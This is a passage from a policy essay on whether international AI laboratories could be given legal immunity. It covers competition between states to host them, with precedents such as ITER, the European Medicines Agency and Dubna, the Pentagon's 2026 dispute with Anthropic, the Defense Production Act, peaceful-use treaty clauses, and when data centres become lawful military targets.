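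The ICC will soon provide better evidence about suppliers. If European banks and technology companies keep serving the court after the main licence expires in April 2027, a determined host and its allies can protect an organisation from a hostile great power. If they drop the court, an AI laboratory should assume that its own suppliers would do the same.

The most useful evidence about seizure would come from a site whose contents the host badly wanted. A data embassy holding a capable foreign model would be a modest test, especially if its owner and the host quarrelled. So would a crisis in which a shared laboratory refused the host's request for help with its defence. Until such a case occurs, estimates of what a host would gain or lose by seizing a site will remain guesses. Governments could improve these guesses by running exercises in which officials play the host and its partners, and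 recording how many days the partners take to agree on a response.

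## Would immunity start a contest to host laboratories?

A government that would gain by seizing a laboratory also has a reason to want it built on its own territory, and it may pay for that. One objection to immune sites is that governments would bid against each other to host them, and that those left out would set up rival laboratories. Members of a shared project bid for the site because the host gains more than the other members, and a strong guarantee of immunity can narrow that difference. But outsiders sponsor rivals because they fear what the project will do to them, and a promise between the project and its host does little to reduce that fear.

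### What a host would pay

Suppose a laboratory is worth 10 to its host state and 6 to another member, and two members want to host it. Each would give up as much as 4 to do so, because a host that gives up 4 is left with 6, the same as if the other had won. If they bid with things that help neither of them, such as tax breaks for foreign suppliers, both can end up with 6.

The two members do better if the winner pays the loser. The bidding then stops at 2, because both members end up with 8. Drawing lots costs nothing and also gives each an average of 8, though the loser of the draw gets less than the winner.

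| How they choose the host | Host ends with | Other member ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Bidding with subsidies that help neither | 6 | 6 |
| Host compensates the other member | 8 | 8 |
| Drawing lots | 10 | 6 |

Suppose 1 of the host's premium of 4 comes from construction contracts, jobs and prestige. The other 3 comes from power, since a host can pressure the staff, watch the network or take the model weights in a crisis. Immunity that prevented this would cut the premium to 1. It would probably also make ordinary membership worth more than 6, because the other members could count on keeping their access.

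Immunity with gaps could have the opposite effect and make states bid more. With no guarantee at all, the partners would keep their best models elsewhere, so the host would have little to seize. A guarantee that looks sound but contains a broad emergency exception would persuade the partners to bring those models in, while leaving the host a way to take them. If the host thought the contents would be worth 60 to it in a crisis, and put the chance of taking them at 10%, its power over the site would be worth 6 instead of 3. It would then bid up to 7.

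The members should also be suspicious of the highest bid. A small neutral state might want only the jobs, while a state with a large army and its own AI programme might offer four times as much because it also values the power. If the members chose the highest bidder, they would tend to pick the host with the strongest motive to break its promise.

### ITER

Choosing a site for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Cadarache in southern France, took four years. According to ITER's *28 June 2005* (2015), a group of Canadian industrialists and academics made the first offer in April 2001, for a site in Ontario. Spain and Japan proposed sites in 2002, and the EU formally proposed Cadarache in 2003. That November the EU's governments chose the French site over the Spanish one. As compensation, Spain got the agency that manages Europe's contributions. The Canadians withdrew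 in December.

France and Japan were the remaining candidates to host ITER, and the other partners split evenly. China and Russia backed Cadarache in France, while South Korea and the United States backed Rokkasho in northern Japan, according to Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005). Ministers met near Washington in December 2003 but could not choose. Over the next 18 months, France suggested it might double its contribution, and EU governments gave the European Commission a mandate to build at Cadarache with as many partners as would join, as SpaceWar reported. Times Higher Education's *Lengthy ITER dispute concludes in favour of France* also describes moments when Europe looked ready to proceed alone. The losing side therefore risked being left out of the project as well as losing the site.

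The partners chose Cadarache on 28 June 2005, on terms that Japan and the EU had already set out in *The roles of the Host and the non-Host for the ITER Project* (2005). Europe would pay half the construction cost and prepare the site. Japan would pay 10%, like the other partners, but supply 20% of the components and 20% of the staff, with the extra coming out of Europe's allocation. Europe would support a Japanese candidate for director-general, hold many council meetings in Japan and accept voting rules that kept it from dominating. Each side would also put €339 million into fusion projects in Japan. If the partners built a demonstration power plant together after ITER, Europe would back Japan to host it.

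Europe's share of construction soon fell from 50% to 45.5%. India joined in December 2005, and the partners raised their total contributions to 110% of the original estimate to create a reserve, as *India Joins ITER Project* (2005) explains. Europe still pays 50% of the original estimate, and each of the six other partners pays 9.1% of the new total.

Based on an estimated cost of about $5 billion, Europe had to pay about $2 billion more than an ordinary partner to host ITER. The net cost to Europe was smaller. ITER says its members deliver nine-tenths of their contributions as finished components, systems or buildings, so European firms earned much of the money.

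Every member also receives all of ITER's scientific results and intellectual property. The partners gave the organisation legal immunities after they had chosen the site. Europe was bidding mainly for contracts, skilled jobs and prestige. A watertight guarantee at an AI site would not remove these benefits, so states would still compete to host it but would offer less.

### The Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency, which assesses new drugs for the EU, had to leave London because of Brexit. EU law gives EU agencies the same immunities in every member state, so no city could offer better legal protection than another. Cities still competed hard for the agency's roughly 900 staff. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Amsterdam to be new home of the EMA* reports 19 bids, though Malta, Dublin and Zagreb withdrew before the vote.

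The governments had agreed on a fast procedure in advance. According to the Council of the EU's timetable, offers closed on 31 July 2017, the European Commission published its assessment on 30 September, and ministers voted on 20 November. After three rounds Amsterdam and Milan had 13 votes each, so the chair drew lots and Amsterdam won. Baczynska, in *Amsterdam to host EU drug agency in lucky-dip thriller*, quotes Sandro Gozi, Italy's EU affairs minister, as saying it was "like losing a final on penalties".

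Italy and the city of Milan went to court over the choice of Amsterdam as the European Medicines Agency's seat, even though Italy had accepted the selection procedure. They lost in July 2022, more than three years after the agency had moved. Agence Europe's *CJEU rejects appeals challenging decisions to locate EMA’s seat in Amsterdam* explains that the judges regarded the choice as a collective act of the national governments, outside the Council's powers. An AI project's members could avoid a similar argument by writing the selection procedure, including any draw, into the founding treaty.

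Drawing lots suits an agency that could work equally well in any of the leading cities. It would suit an AI laboratory only if the members first excluded every candidate that lacked enough electricity, a good security record or a credible promise of immunity.

### Dubna

The nearest historical parallel to a rival laboratory is the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, north of Moscow, which was prompted by CERN. CERN was founded in 1954, and eleven communist states set up JINR on 26 March 1956. CERN Courier records that the Soviet government had pressed for it. According to JINR's *History*, the Soviet Union provided the site and paid half the costs, while China paid a fifth. When JINR's large accelerator started up in 1957, it reached the highest energies of any machine in the world.

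Judging by the dates, the Soviet Union may have invited its allies to Dubna in response to CERN, but it already had a nuclear institute and an accelerator there and could have had its own reasons. If Moscow was reacting to anything, it was to a Western laboratory that it did not belong to, and CERN's immunity played no obvious part.

The rivalry did little harm. The two laboratories exchanged staff and equipment throughout the Cold War, and in 2014 they agreed to observe each other's governing councils (CERN Courier, *CERN-JINR reciprocal observers*, 2015). When CERN ended its ties with Russia, it made an exception for Dubna. Both sides published their physics research, and neither could have used a new particle to dominate the other.

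AI laboratories would have much more reason to hide their work and hurry. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how other governments might react if the United States seemed about to gain overwhelming power from AI. Its main concern is a preventive attack, but it also mentions that governments trying to keep pace might develop and deploy AI more recklessly. A group of nine countries with the best AI could alarm outsiders in the same way.

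Patell and Guest give two reasons to doubt a leading state's promise not to abuse its power. Penalties would deter the state less as it grew stronger, as would also happen with a host. Its intentions may also change, through an election or because power changes its leaders. A multinational laboratory would reduce the problem of changing intentions, but its members as a group could still become too strong for anyone to punish.

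Immunity wouldn't solve either problem for outsiders. It stops the host from taking the laboratory from the other members, but a government in Beijing or Delhi may fear all the members equally. An outsider would care more about whether it could join later, send inspectors or use the models. Patell and Guest suggest that rivals may doubt that AI will give anyone overwhelming power, or that the leader would use it to destroy them. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent drastic action.

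### Bids for data centres

Governments already compete to host AI facilities, but mostly data centres. A data centre holds chips and needs a lot of power and a fairly small staff. A laboratory also has the researchers who know how to make the next model and the managers who decide what to train and release. A country that hosts only a data centre gains investment and perhaps some computing time, but learns little about building frontier models.

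At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Malaysia and Switzerland presented themselves as hosts, according to Digital Watch's summary of the session, *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026). Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, offered energy, water and fast approval. He argued that a country short of these can't import another country's water system or electricity grid, but can put its data centre in that country. Alexandre Fasel, a senior Swiss diplomat, stressed neutrality, stability and scientific expertise. He also mentioned Apertus, a Swiss AI model whose weights and training data are public, and a network that gives participating countries access to a supercomputer in Lugano.

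Bahrain and Saudi Arabia compete more through law. Since 2018 Bahrain has let foreign law govern designated cloud services on its territory, subject to approval of each provider, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026). The Saudi draft discussed earlier would go further but would let ministers end agreements on security grounds. That kind of gap raises a host's premium, although a data centre holding another government's tax records is much less valuable to seize than a frontier model.

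A state cannot secure AI chips just by passing a generous law. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) notes that the Biden administration had left Saudi Arabia off the list of 18 countries with the easiest access to American AI chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule behind that list in May 2025, but American companies still need licences for many sales to the region.

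The hosts are not offering to house laboratories. Cathy Li, who leads the Forum's work on AI, said that many countries keep their training data and model training at home and allow only the running of finished models to cross borders. Fasel wanted common terms for data embassies, like the Vienna Convention for ordinary embassies, so that each pair of countries would not have to negotiate from scratch.

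The Forum and the consulting firm Bain published such terms in May 2026. They want hosts to log every request for access to a guest's data, accept independent audits, agree on exit plans and require AI safety tests suited to how sensitive the work is. If most hosts adopted the terms, they would compete less by weakening protections and more on price and power supply. The terms are voluntary, though, and a host with little to offer besides weak protections has the most reason to ignore them.

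Hosts could also ask for access to AI models, which would be more useful than rent and would not require immunity. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, wants mid-sized countries to build data centres for American AI companies in return for guaranteed access to their models, on the same terms as American customers. He thinks a country would need to build about a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years to get such a deal. He would sign with companies instead of with Washington, because the US government can bring unrelated disputes into the negotiations, as it did with Britain in December 2025 when it brought up food standards during technology talks. The companies would then have a commercial reason to lobby against cutting the host off.

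### Europe's gigafactories

The largest public contest is for the EU's "AI gigafactories", big data centres that companies, universities and governments would share. An informal call in 2025 drew 77 proposals for sites in Germany, Spain, Poland and at least seven other countries, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. On 30 July 2026 the Commission opened the formal competition to host up to seven of them. The EU would give up to €500 million to each of four smaller projects and up to €1 billion to each of three larger ones, a maximum of €5 billion that national governments would match, according to the Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*.

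The Spanish state and the regional government of Catalonia have joined the bank Santander and the telecoms company Telefónica in a bid for an EU AI gigafactory, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The telecoms companies Telia and Nokia have formed a group to spread one gigafactory across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* (2026).

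But enthusiasm has cooled now that bidders have to commit money. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* cites participants who doubt that enough companies want to rent chips for training. The public money covers only part of the cost of the chips and none of the cost of buildings or electricity. Only €1 billion of the EU's €5 billion is available before the next long-term budget. The Commission has moved the deadline for bids on the larger sites from 12 November to 30 December, and bids for the smaller ones are due in February 2027.

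Open Future's critical essay *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) warns that public buyers will have to guarantee demand for sites that need €4–5 billion each. That risk is real, but the EU has handled the competition between governments sensibly. A single call with fixed limits keeps them from outbidding each other without end, and EU law restricts what they can add on their own. States competing for an international laboratory would have no similar authority to limit their bids unless they created one.

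### Bids for laboratories

Britain has made the clearest recent attempt to attract a frontier developer. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk (AI News, 2026). British officials then drew up proposals for a larger Anthropic office in London and a second stock market listing there, according to Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London*, which cites the *Financial Times*. The report does not mention legal immunity. Britain's offer was attractive because its government was friendlier to Anthropic than Washington had been.

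Governments can also compete for control by buying shares. Klaassen (2026) writes in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* that the US government has taken stakes in 40 companies, beginning in August 2025 with 9.9% of the chip maker Intel. It paid $8.9 billion for the Intel stake, much of it in grants it had already promised the company. Klaassen sees the purchases as attempts to gain control of strategic industries, including chips, critical minerals, quantum computing and nuclear energy.

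A member state that gave up all power over a shared laboratory could get around the host agreement by buying a large stake in the contractor that trains the models, or in the firm that repairs the chips. The founding treaty could require the other members' consent for such purchases. Without that rule, immunity might lead states to compete for the site's suppliers instead of the site.

### A laboratory for the middle powers

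In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, published the most developed plan for a new shared laboratory outside the two AI superpowers. They estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. Their chart shows the equivalent of about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip) in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries together.

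Abecassis and colleagues argue that a country without frontier AI has two bad choices. It can depend on American or Chinese models, whose owners might copy its data, cut off its access or build in values it does not share. Or it can limit its use of them and fall behind other countries in industry, science and war. Free models trail the frontier and could disappear if governments decide that publishing them is too dangerous. National champions would each pay for the same infrastructure. The paper's proposal is therefore for mid-sized countries to share the high fixed cost of training, while each pays for its own use.

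The partnership would concentrate its researchers in a few core facilities. There would be fewer facilities than member states, so the members would have to compete for them or agree on how to allocate them. Abecassis and colleagues leave that choice to the founders.

Their supply of chips already looks late. They counted on having five gigafactories by 2027, each with more than 100,000 advanced chips. The EU now plans to sign contracts in 2027 and allows up to 18 months before a site opens, so most would open in 2028 or later. The sites must also serve many other customers.

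Abecassis and colleagues mention tens of billions for infrastructure, but Leicht guesses that a project able to match the frontier would need about $500 billion over four years and some 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a later and faster generation. The EU hopes the gigafactories will attract about €30 billion. The estimates differ because Abecassis and colleagues hope that better algorithms can replace some of the spending. They point to companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral, which came close to the frontier on smaller budgets. Leicht thinks a newcomer must copy what the leading companies do, with similar resources. His figure is a personal estimate, but nobody has yet secured a lasting place at the frontier on a smaller budget.

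He also expects members to defect. Britain, Japan and South Korea may prefer their own deals with Washington. The United States could retaliate with tariffs or by withholding intelligence, chips or the AI coding tools that researchers now rely on. If the members stayed united, they could respond by limiting supplies of the machines and memory that chip makers need.

Abecassis and colleagues believe the partnership could influence the rules for AI without leading the field. It would give its members bargaining power, and its emphasis on responsible development might push other companies to improve as they competed for the same researchers. But the partnership would also try to reach the frontier and possibly pass it, so it would add another competitor to the race before it did much to restrain the others.

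Suppose the United States and China each had a 20% chance of refusing a proposed limit on dangerous AI work, independently of each other. The chance that both accepted would be 64%. Adding a third developer with the same chance of refusing would lower the chance that all three accepted to 51%. To bring the figure back to about 65%, the third developer would have to put enough pressure on the other two to halve their chances of refusing. If it exerted the same pressure and also promised in advance to accept any limit the other two agreed on, the figure would be 81%.

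The partnership could therefore act mainly as a check if its founding treaty contained that promise. Its members might dislike this arrangement because they would be accepting rules that two rivals had written, but they could insist on a seat at the talks in return. Immunity would help protect the arrangement, since a host that seized the laboratory could also abandon the promise.

### Harms and benefits of bidding

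Delay in choosing a site could cost many times what a host might offer in land and tax breaks. Leicht thinks that each six months before a project by mid-sized countries starts would add at least $100 billion to its price. At that rate, an 18-month deadlock like the one that followed the ITER ministers' meeting in December 2003 would add at least $300 billion.

The risk that states will compete by weakening safety rules depends on who writes the rules. If the host's law governs safety at the site, a candidate can win by promising lax enforcement. It has much less room to do this when the founding treaty sets the rules and provides for inspectors from several countries. ITER combines the two approaches. The organisation has immunities, but its treaty requires it to follow French nuclear safety law, and in early 2022 the French regulator held up assembly of the reactor until ITER had dealt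 with the regulator's concerns.

A private company looking for a haven is a harder case, because a small state could grant it immunity with no partners to object. The company would still be subject to its home state's law, as Anthropic was in June, and other governments could bar its models from their markets. Governments can also turn investors down, as the Philippines did when it refused embassy-style status for the hub at New Clark City despite the promised jobs.

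Duplicated risky work is the most serious harm on the list, and it comes mostly from outsiders. Two laboratories racing in secret may each skip tests that a single laboratory would have run. Laboratories that share safety results, as CERN and Dubna shared equipment, could check each other's work, but they would have to agree on what was safe to share.

Some competition between hosts would help the laboratory. Before it chooses a site, it can ask each candidate to accept foreign inspectors, a long notice period and arbitration abroad, and threaten to go elsewhere. Once it has installed billions of dollars' worth of chips, that threat is weak and the host has the advantage. The founders of the European Future AI Initiative have not announced a seat, so they still have the advantage. Competition also lets a country with cheap electricity but no AI industry join a project that it could not otherwise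 afford to join on good terms.

### Ways to make hosting matter less

CERN's provisional council picked Geneva as the laboratory's site in October 1952, ahead of Arnhem, Copenhagen and a site near Paris, before governments had signed the CERN convention. Hosting the laboratory was not obviously desirable then, and opponents in Geneva forced a referendum in 1953, which its supporters won by roughly 16,500 votes to 7,300. Governments now know that AI could be extremely valuable, but they do not know which project will produce the valuable models. It is easiest to choose a host before the laboratory has model weights that a state could seize.

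Rotating offices among the members would be easier than rotating machines. The members could hold council meetings and base the secretariat in different countries, much as Japan got a share of ITER's headquarters functions. They couldn't sensibly move a power station every few years, but chips age quickly, so each new generation of the cluster could go to another member while the old site kept its buildings and grid connection. The treaty should fix the order and dates, unlike Europe's promise to support Japan as host of the plant after ITER, which applies only if the partners build one together. Several are planning their own. Rotation also adds a risk, because a host near the end of its turn would lose less by seizing the site.

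Several permanent sites would divide the jobs and contracts, and no member would depend entirely on one host. Abecassis and colleagues accept that concentrating the computing still improves performance somewhat. To limit the risk of theft, the members could put chips in many countries but keep complete models in only two or three. States would then compete for those few sites, where the host's power over the laboratory would matter most.

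For a first laboratory, it seems best for the members to agree on the safety rules and a shortlist of trustworthy hosts, then draw lots among those hosts. The winner would compensate the others on terms fixed beforehand. The draw would stop the bidding, and the compensation would make losing tolerable, but candidates might still spend heavily to get onto the shortlist.

### What would settle the question

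Nobody has run a contest for an AI laboratory with full immunity, so how much more a host would offer for a laboratory it could control is unknown. The members of a new project could measure this by asking each candidate for two sealed offers, one for an ordinary laboratory under the host's own law and one for a laboratory with full immunity, foreign inspectors and no emergency exception. The gap between the offers would show roughly how much the candidate valued control. A candidate that guessed the purpose might make the offers equal, but it would then have to pay the higher price for a site it could not control.

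The coming year should provide some evidence without any experiment. If the European Future AI Initiative's founders decide to give it immunity before they choose its seat, the bids will show whether interest in hosting it rises or falls. If Saudi Arabia passes the law, its first agreement with a guest country will show whether guests accept a broad security exception when the electricity and terms are good enough. Evidence about rival laboratories will take longer, because it depends on what excluded governments do in the year or two after a shared laboratory trains a model near the frontier, and on whether offering them a place changes their plans.

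## Could an immune site stay out of military hands?

A state that paid heavily to host a laboratory may want the laboratory's models for defence, and it can often get them without sending in soldiers. Governments can order a company to serve the army first, threaten its other business, control which researchers get security clearance, or copy the model weights. Legal immunity would block some of this pressure on the organisation itself, but very little of the pressure on its contractors, suppliers and staff. It would do even less to stop a hostile state from bombing the site.

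### Getting a model without a raid

Member states fund a shared laboratory and buy its work, so they can put pressure on it. A defence ministry can sign a large contract, wait until the laboratory has hired people to fulfil it, and then demand looser terms. A finance ministry can withhold the year's contribution until the director agrees.

Security clearances give a government a less obvious power over a laboratory. Anthropic could support classified projects only after the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had vetted it for 18 months. If an international laboratory left vetting to its member states, any of them could exclude a researcher by refusing or withdrawing a clearance, without telling the others why. J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954, partly because he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Cleared staff also owe secrecy to their own government.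 An engineer who had secretly helped an army adapt the laboratory's model might commit a crime by telling the director. The common vetting suggested earlier would need a right of appeal, and the founding treaty could require members to let staff report military work to the council.

A government may not need to steal the weights if the laboratory gives copies to its member states. Its army could then retrain a copy for its own purposes, and the laboratory might never find out. Anthropic has similarly little control over the Pentagon's use of its model Claude. Once Claude runs on the military's systems, Anthropic cannot change the model, switch it off or see what soldiers ask it, so it must rely on the military to keep to any limits in the contract.

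### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon would not accept even such a promise. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than the public had. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

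Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing laws do not address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, thought that no private company should have a veto over military operations. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

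Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal decision, dated 3 March, relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with the company. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

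The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252, first passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who creates the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
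| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The government acted because of a contract dispute |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Congress had written Section 3252 to deal with hidden sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin also ruled that Hegseth had no legal authority for the wider ban on doing business with the company.

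The Washington judges had "no quarrel" with that reading of Section 3252, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but they were applying the other law. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority held that this counts as manipulating the product, even if the company has good reasons. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and the Pentagon had kept giving it work until the contract talks failed.

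Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and would have limited "manipulation" to deliberate deception or subversion because the law lists it alongside sabotage and malicious tampering. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that under the majority's reading, the government could label any software supplier that can cut off customers who don't pay. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticises Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty soldiers face when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That is a fair worry, but the Pentagon could also deal with it by choosing another supplier, which both courts accepted it may do.

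The appeals court's decision is not final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all of the court's active judges to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

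An international laboratory that trained its models to refuse military work could lose American defence customers in the same way, but this would do it little harm, since it wouldn't want those customers. Hegseth's wider ban would have been far more dangerous. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the US military, so a similar ban on a laboratory could cut it off from most of the world's cloud computing.

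Anthropic kept its two restrictions without immunity, but lost its defence business. It could keep them partly because the Pentagon had other suppliers, and Hegseth told the company at the February meeting that those suppliers had never raised such concerns. The MAGIC proposal would give one laboratory a worldwide monopoly on frontier AI, leaving the Pentagon with nobody else to buy from. The government would then have a much stronger reason to compel the laboratory.

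### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and has to renew most of it periodically. The act mainly lets the president make companies accept orders considered necessary for national defence and fill them before other orders. The president can also decide how companies allocate materials, services and facilities. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can be fined up to $10,000 and imprisoned for up to a year, and the government can ask a court to enforce the order. The Pentagon attaches priority ratings to hundreds of thousands of orders a year, mostly without controversy. In 2020, during the pandemic, the first Trump administration used the law to make General Motors produce ventilators.

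Other parts of the law let the government lend to suppliers, buy from them in advance and demand information. In 2023 President Biden used the law in an executive order that required AI developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The government could probably use the Act to make an AI company serve the Pentagon before its other customers. It is less clear whether the government could make the company abandon its usual terms. The Commerce Department's regulations let a company reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its "regularly established terms of sale". Anthropic could argue that its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were regular terms, since they had been in every version of its policy for the Pentagon. The government could answer that Anthropic had often changed its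 other terms for particular customers, and that the Commerce Department can rewrite its regulations.

An order to train a new model that never refuses a request would be harder to defend. Anthropic could argue that it doesn't sell such a product, and that forcing it to make one would violate its freedom of speech. No court has ruled on either point, because Hegseth never carried out the threat.

The Act gives the government a weaker basis for taking the weights outright. It once contained a power to requisition property, but Congress let that expire in 1953. Its definition of "materials" includes technical information that goes with a product, and a determined administration might argue that this covers weights. The owner would then have a good claim for compensation.

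Other countries have similar powers. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and a French law of 2023 lets the government make companies put military orders first.

### The Nvidia report

In November 2026 *The Washington Post* reported that officials had discussed using the Act to put pressure on the board of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Jensen Huang had resigned as its chief executive on 12 November after reports about his private life, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. According to three unnamed people quoted by the newspaper, Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and other officials discussed this the weekend before. Attack of the Fanboy quotes one of the three, an administration official, as saying that the government could have forced Nvidia to shift more of its production to military projects.

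A Pentagon official, also unnamed, denied the report and said the conversations "never happened". The newspaper's sources did not know whether anyone had passed the idea to Nvidia or Trump. Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board* adds that the board did not see the talks as a threat, according to someone familiar with its thinking. Because both sides' sources are anonymous, it is hard to know what was said.

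Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, who studies the Act, said its text does not support tying Nvidia up in government contracts to influence its choice of chief executive. He thought export controls, which Washington had used against Anthropic in June, would have been more effective. Even if he is right about the Act, the government can lawfully put genuine military orders first, and if those orders were large enough, a laboratory in Geneva would wait longer for its chips. The United States would not have broken any promise to the laboratory unless its founding treaty required members to let its orders through on equal terms.

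### Clauses that require peaceful use

The founding treaties of several international bodies rule out military work. Under CERN's convention, the organisation shall have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. Armies can read CERN's papers like anyone else, but the publication rule keeps any member from gaining a secret advantage and would make a secret weapons project stand out.

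The rule restricts what CERN does, but not how governments use its discoveries. That is good enough for particle physics, because an army would need many years to turn a new particle into a weapon, if it ever could. The same rule would give weaker protection for AI, because an army could use a published model the day it was released.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 relies on inspection. It bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, though soldiers may help with research. Any state with a vote under the treaty can send observers, who have free access at any time to every station, installation and piece of equipment. Governments have carried out dozens of inspections since the 1960s. The treaty stayed in force through the 1982 war between Britain and Argentina, two of its original members, over the Falkland Islands, which lie north of the area it covers.

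But countries never had much military reason to put a base in Antarctica, and a base is easy to see. Inspectors have had more trouble with dual-use equipment, such as the satellite ground stations that several countries run there. These stations serve scientists but could also help armed forces with navigation or intelligence, and an inspector can't tell from the antenna where the data goes.

An AI model is more like the antenna than the base, because the same weights can summarise medical records, plan a supply convoy and look for weaknesses in a power grid. In April 2026 Anthropic began offering its Mythos model for cyber defence. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency started using it, although the agency is part of the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a risk. Attackers can exploit the same flaws that a model finds for defenders to fix. Nuclear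 inspectors can weigh the material, and they treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. AI inspectors have no similar quantity to measure, because an army can use a model without changing it.

Drafters would have to choose what exactly to forbid.

| What the clause forbids | How inspectors could check | How a state could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Military work at the site | Read project records and training data, and interview staff | Adapt the finished model somewhere else |
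| Military customers | Check who is behind each account | Buy access through a civilian agency or a company |
| Certain uses, such as choosing targets | Monitor what users ask the model | Split the task into harmless-looking questions |

The second and third rules can work only if the laboratory keeps the weights and lets members use the model over a network, so that the laboratory can see their questions. Members might object to a foreign organisation reading what their ministries ask. They would also lose the copies that might protect them if the host seized the site. The split key described earlier would ease this conflict, because no member could run the model alone.

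Members can also change what a clause means without changing its words. The European Space Agency's convention limits it to "exclusively peaceful purposes". But in November 2025 its members committed more than €1 billion to a satellite programme for civilian, security and defence use, because governments now generally read "peaceful" as "not aggressive". Under the International Space Station agreement, each partner decides whether a planned use of the parts it provides is peaceful. An AI laboratory's treaty should therefore list the forbidden uses and let someone other than the member that wants the work decide whether it is allowed. Otherwise the clause would probably stop applying in the first serious war.

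### When a data centre becomes a target

If a laboratory does work for an army, the army's enemies may be entitled to attack it. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a target must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage at the time. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but most governments regard this test as binding on everyone. The United States interprets the test broadly, to include industries that sustain an enemy's war effort.

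A data centre that runs an air force's targeting software would meet the test, and one that only processes bank payments would not. A data centre that does both can be a lawful target, but the attacker must call off the strike if it expects the harm to civilians to be excessive. Lawyers disagree about whether this harm includes a hospital losing its records. The *Tallinn Manual*, a leading study of the law on cyber warfare, reports that most of its experts thought data is not an "object". On that view, the rules on attacks may not prohibit an enemy from remotely deleting a civilian laboratory's model weights.

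"Purpose" means intended future use, so a laboratory can become a target before any army has used its models. In a war, an enemy could cite the members' own plans, including the military benefits that Abecassis and colleagues expect from their partnership, as evidence of military purpose.

In peacetime, the UN Charter forbids bombing another country's laboratory except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, but governments have done it anyway. In June 1981 Israel destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. The reactor was under international inspection, and the attack killed a French technician. The Security Council condemned the attack unanimously but imposed no sanctions. International inspectors and foreign staff did not protect the site from a government that believed its survival was at stake.

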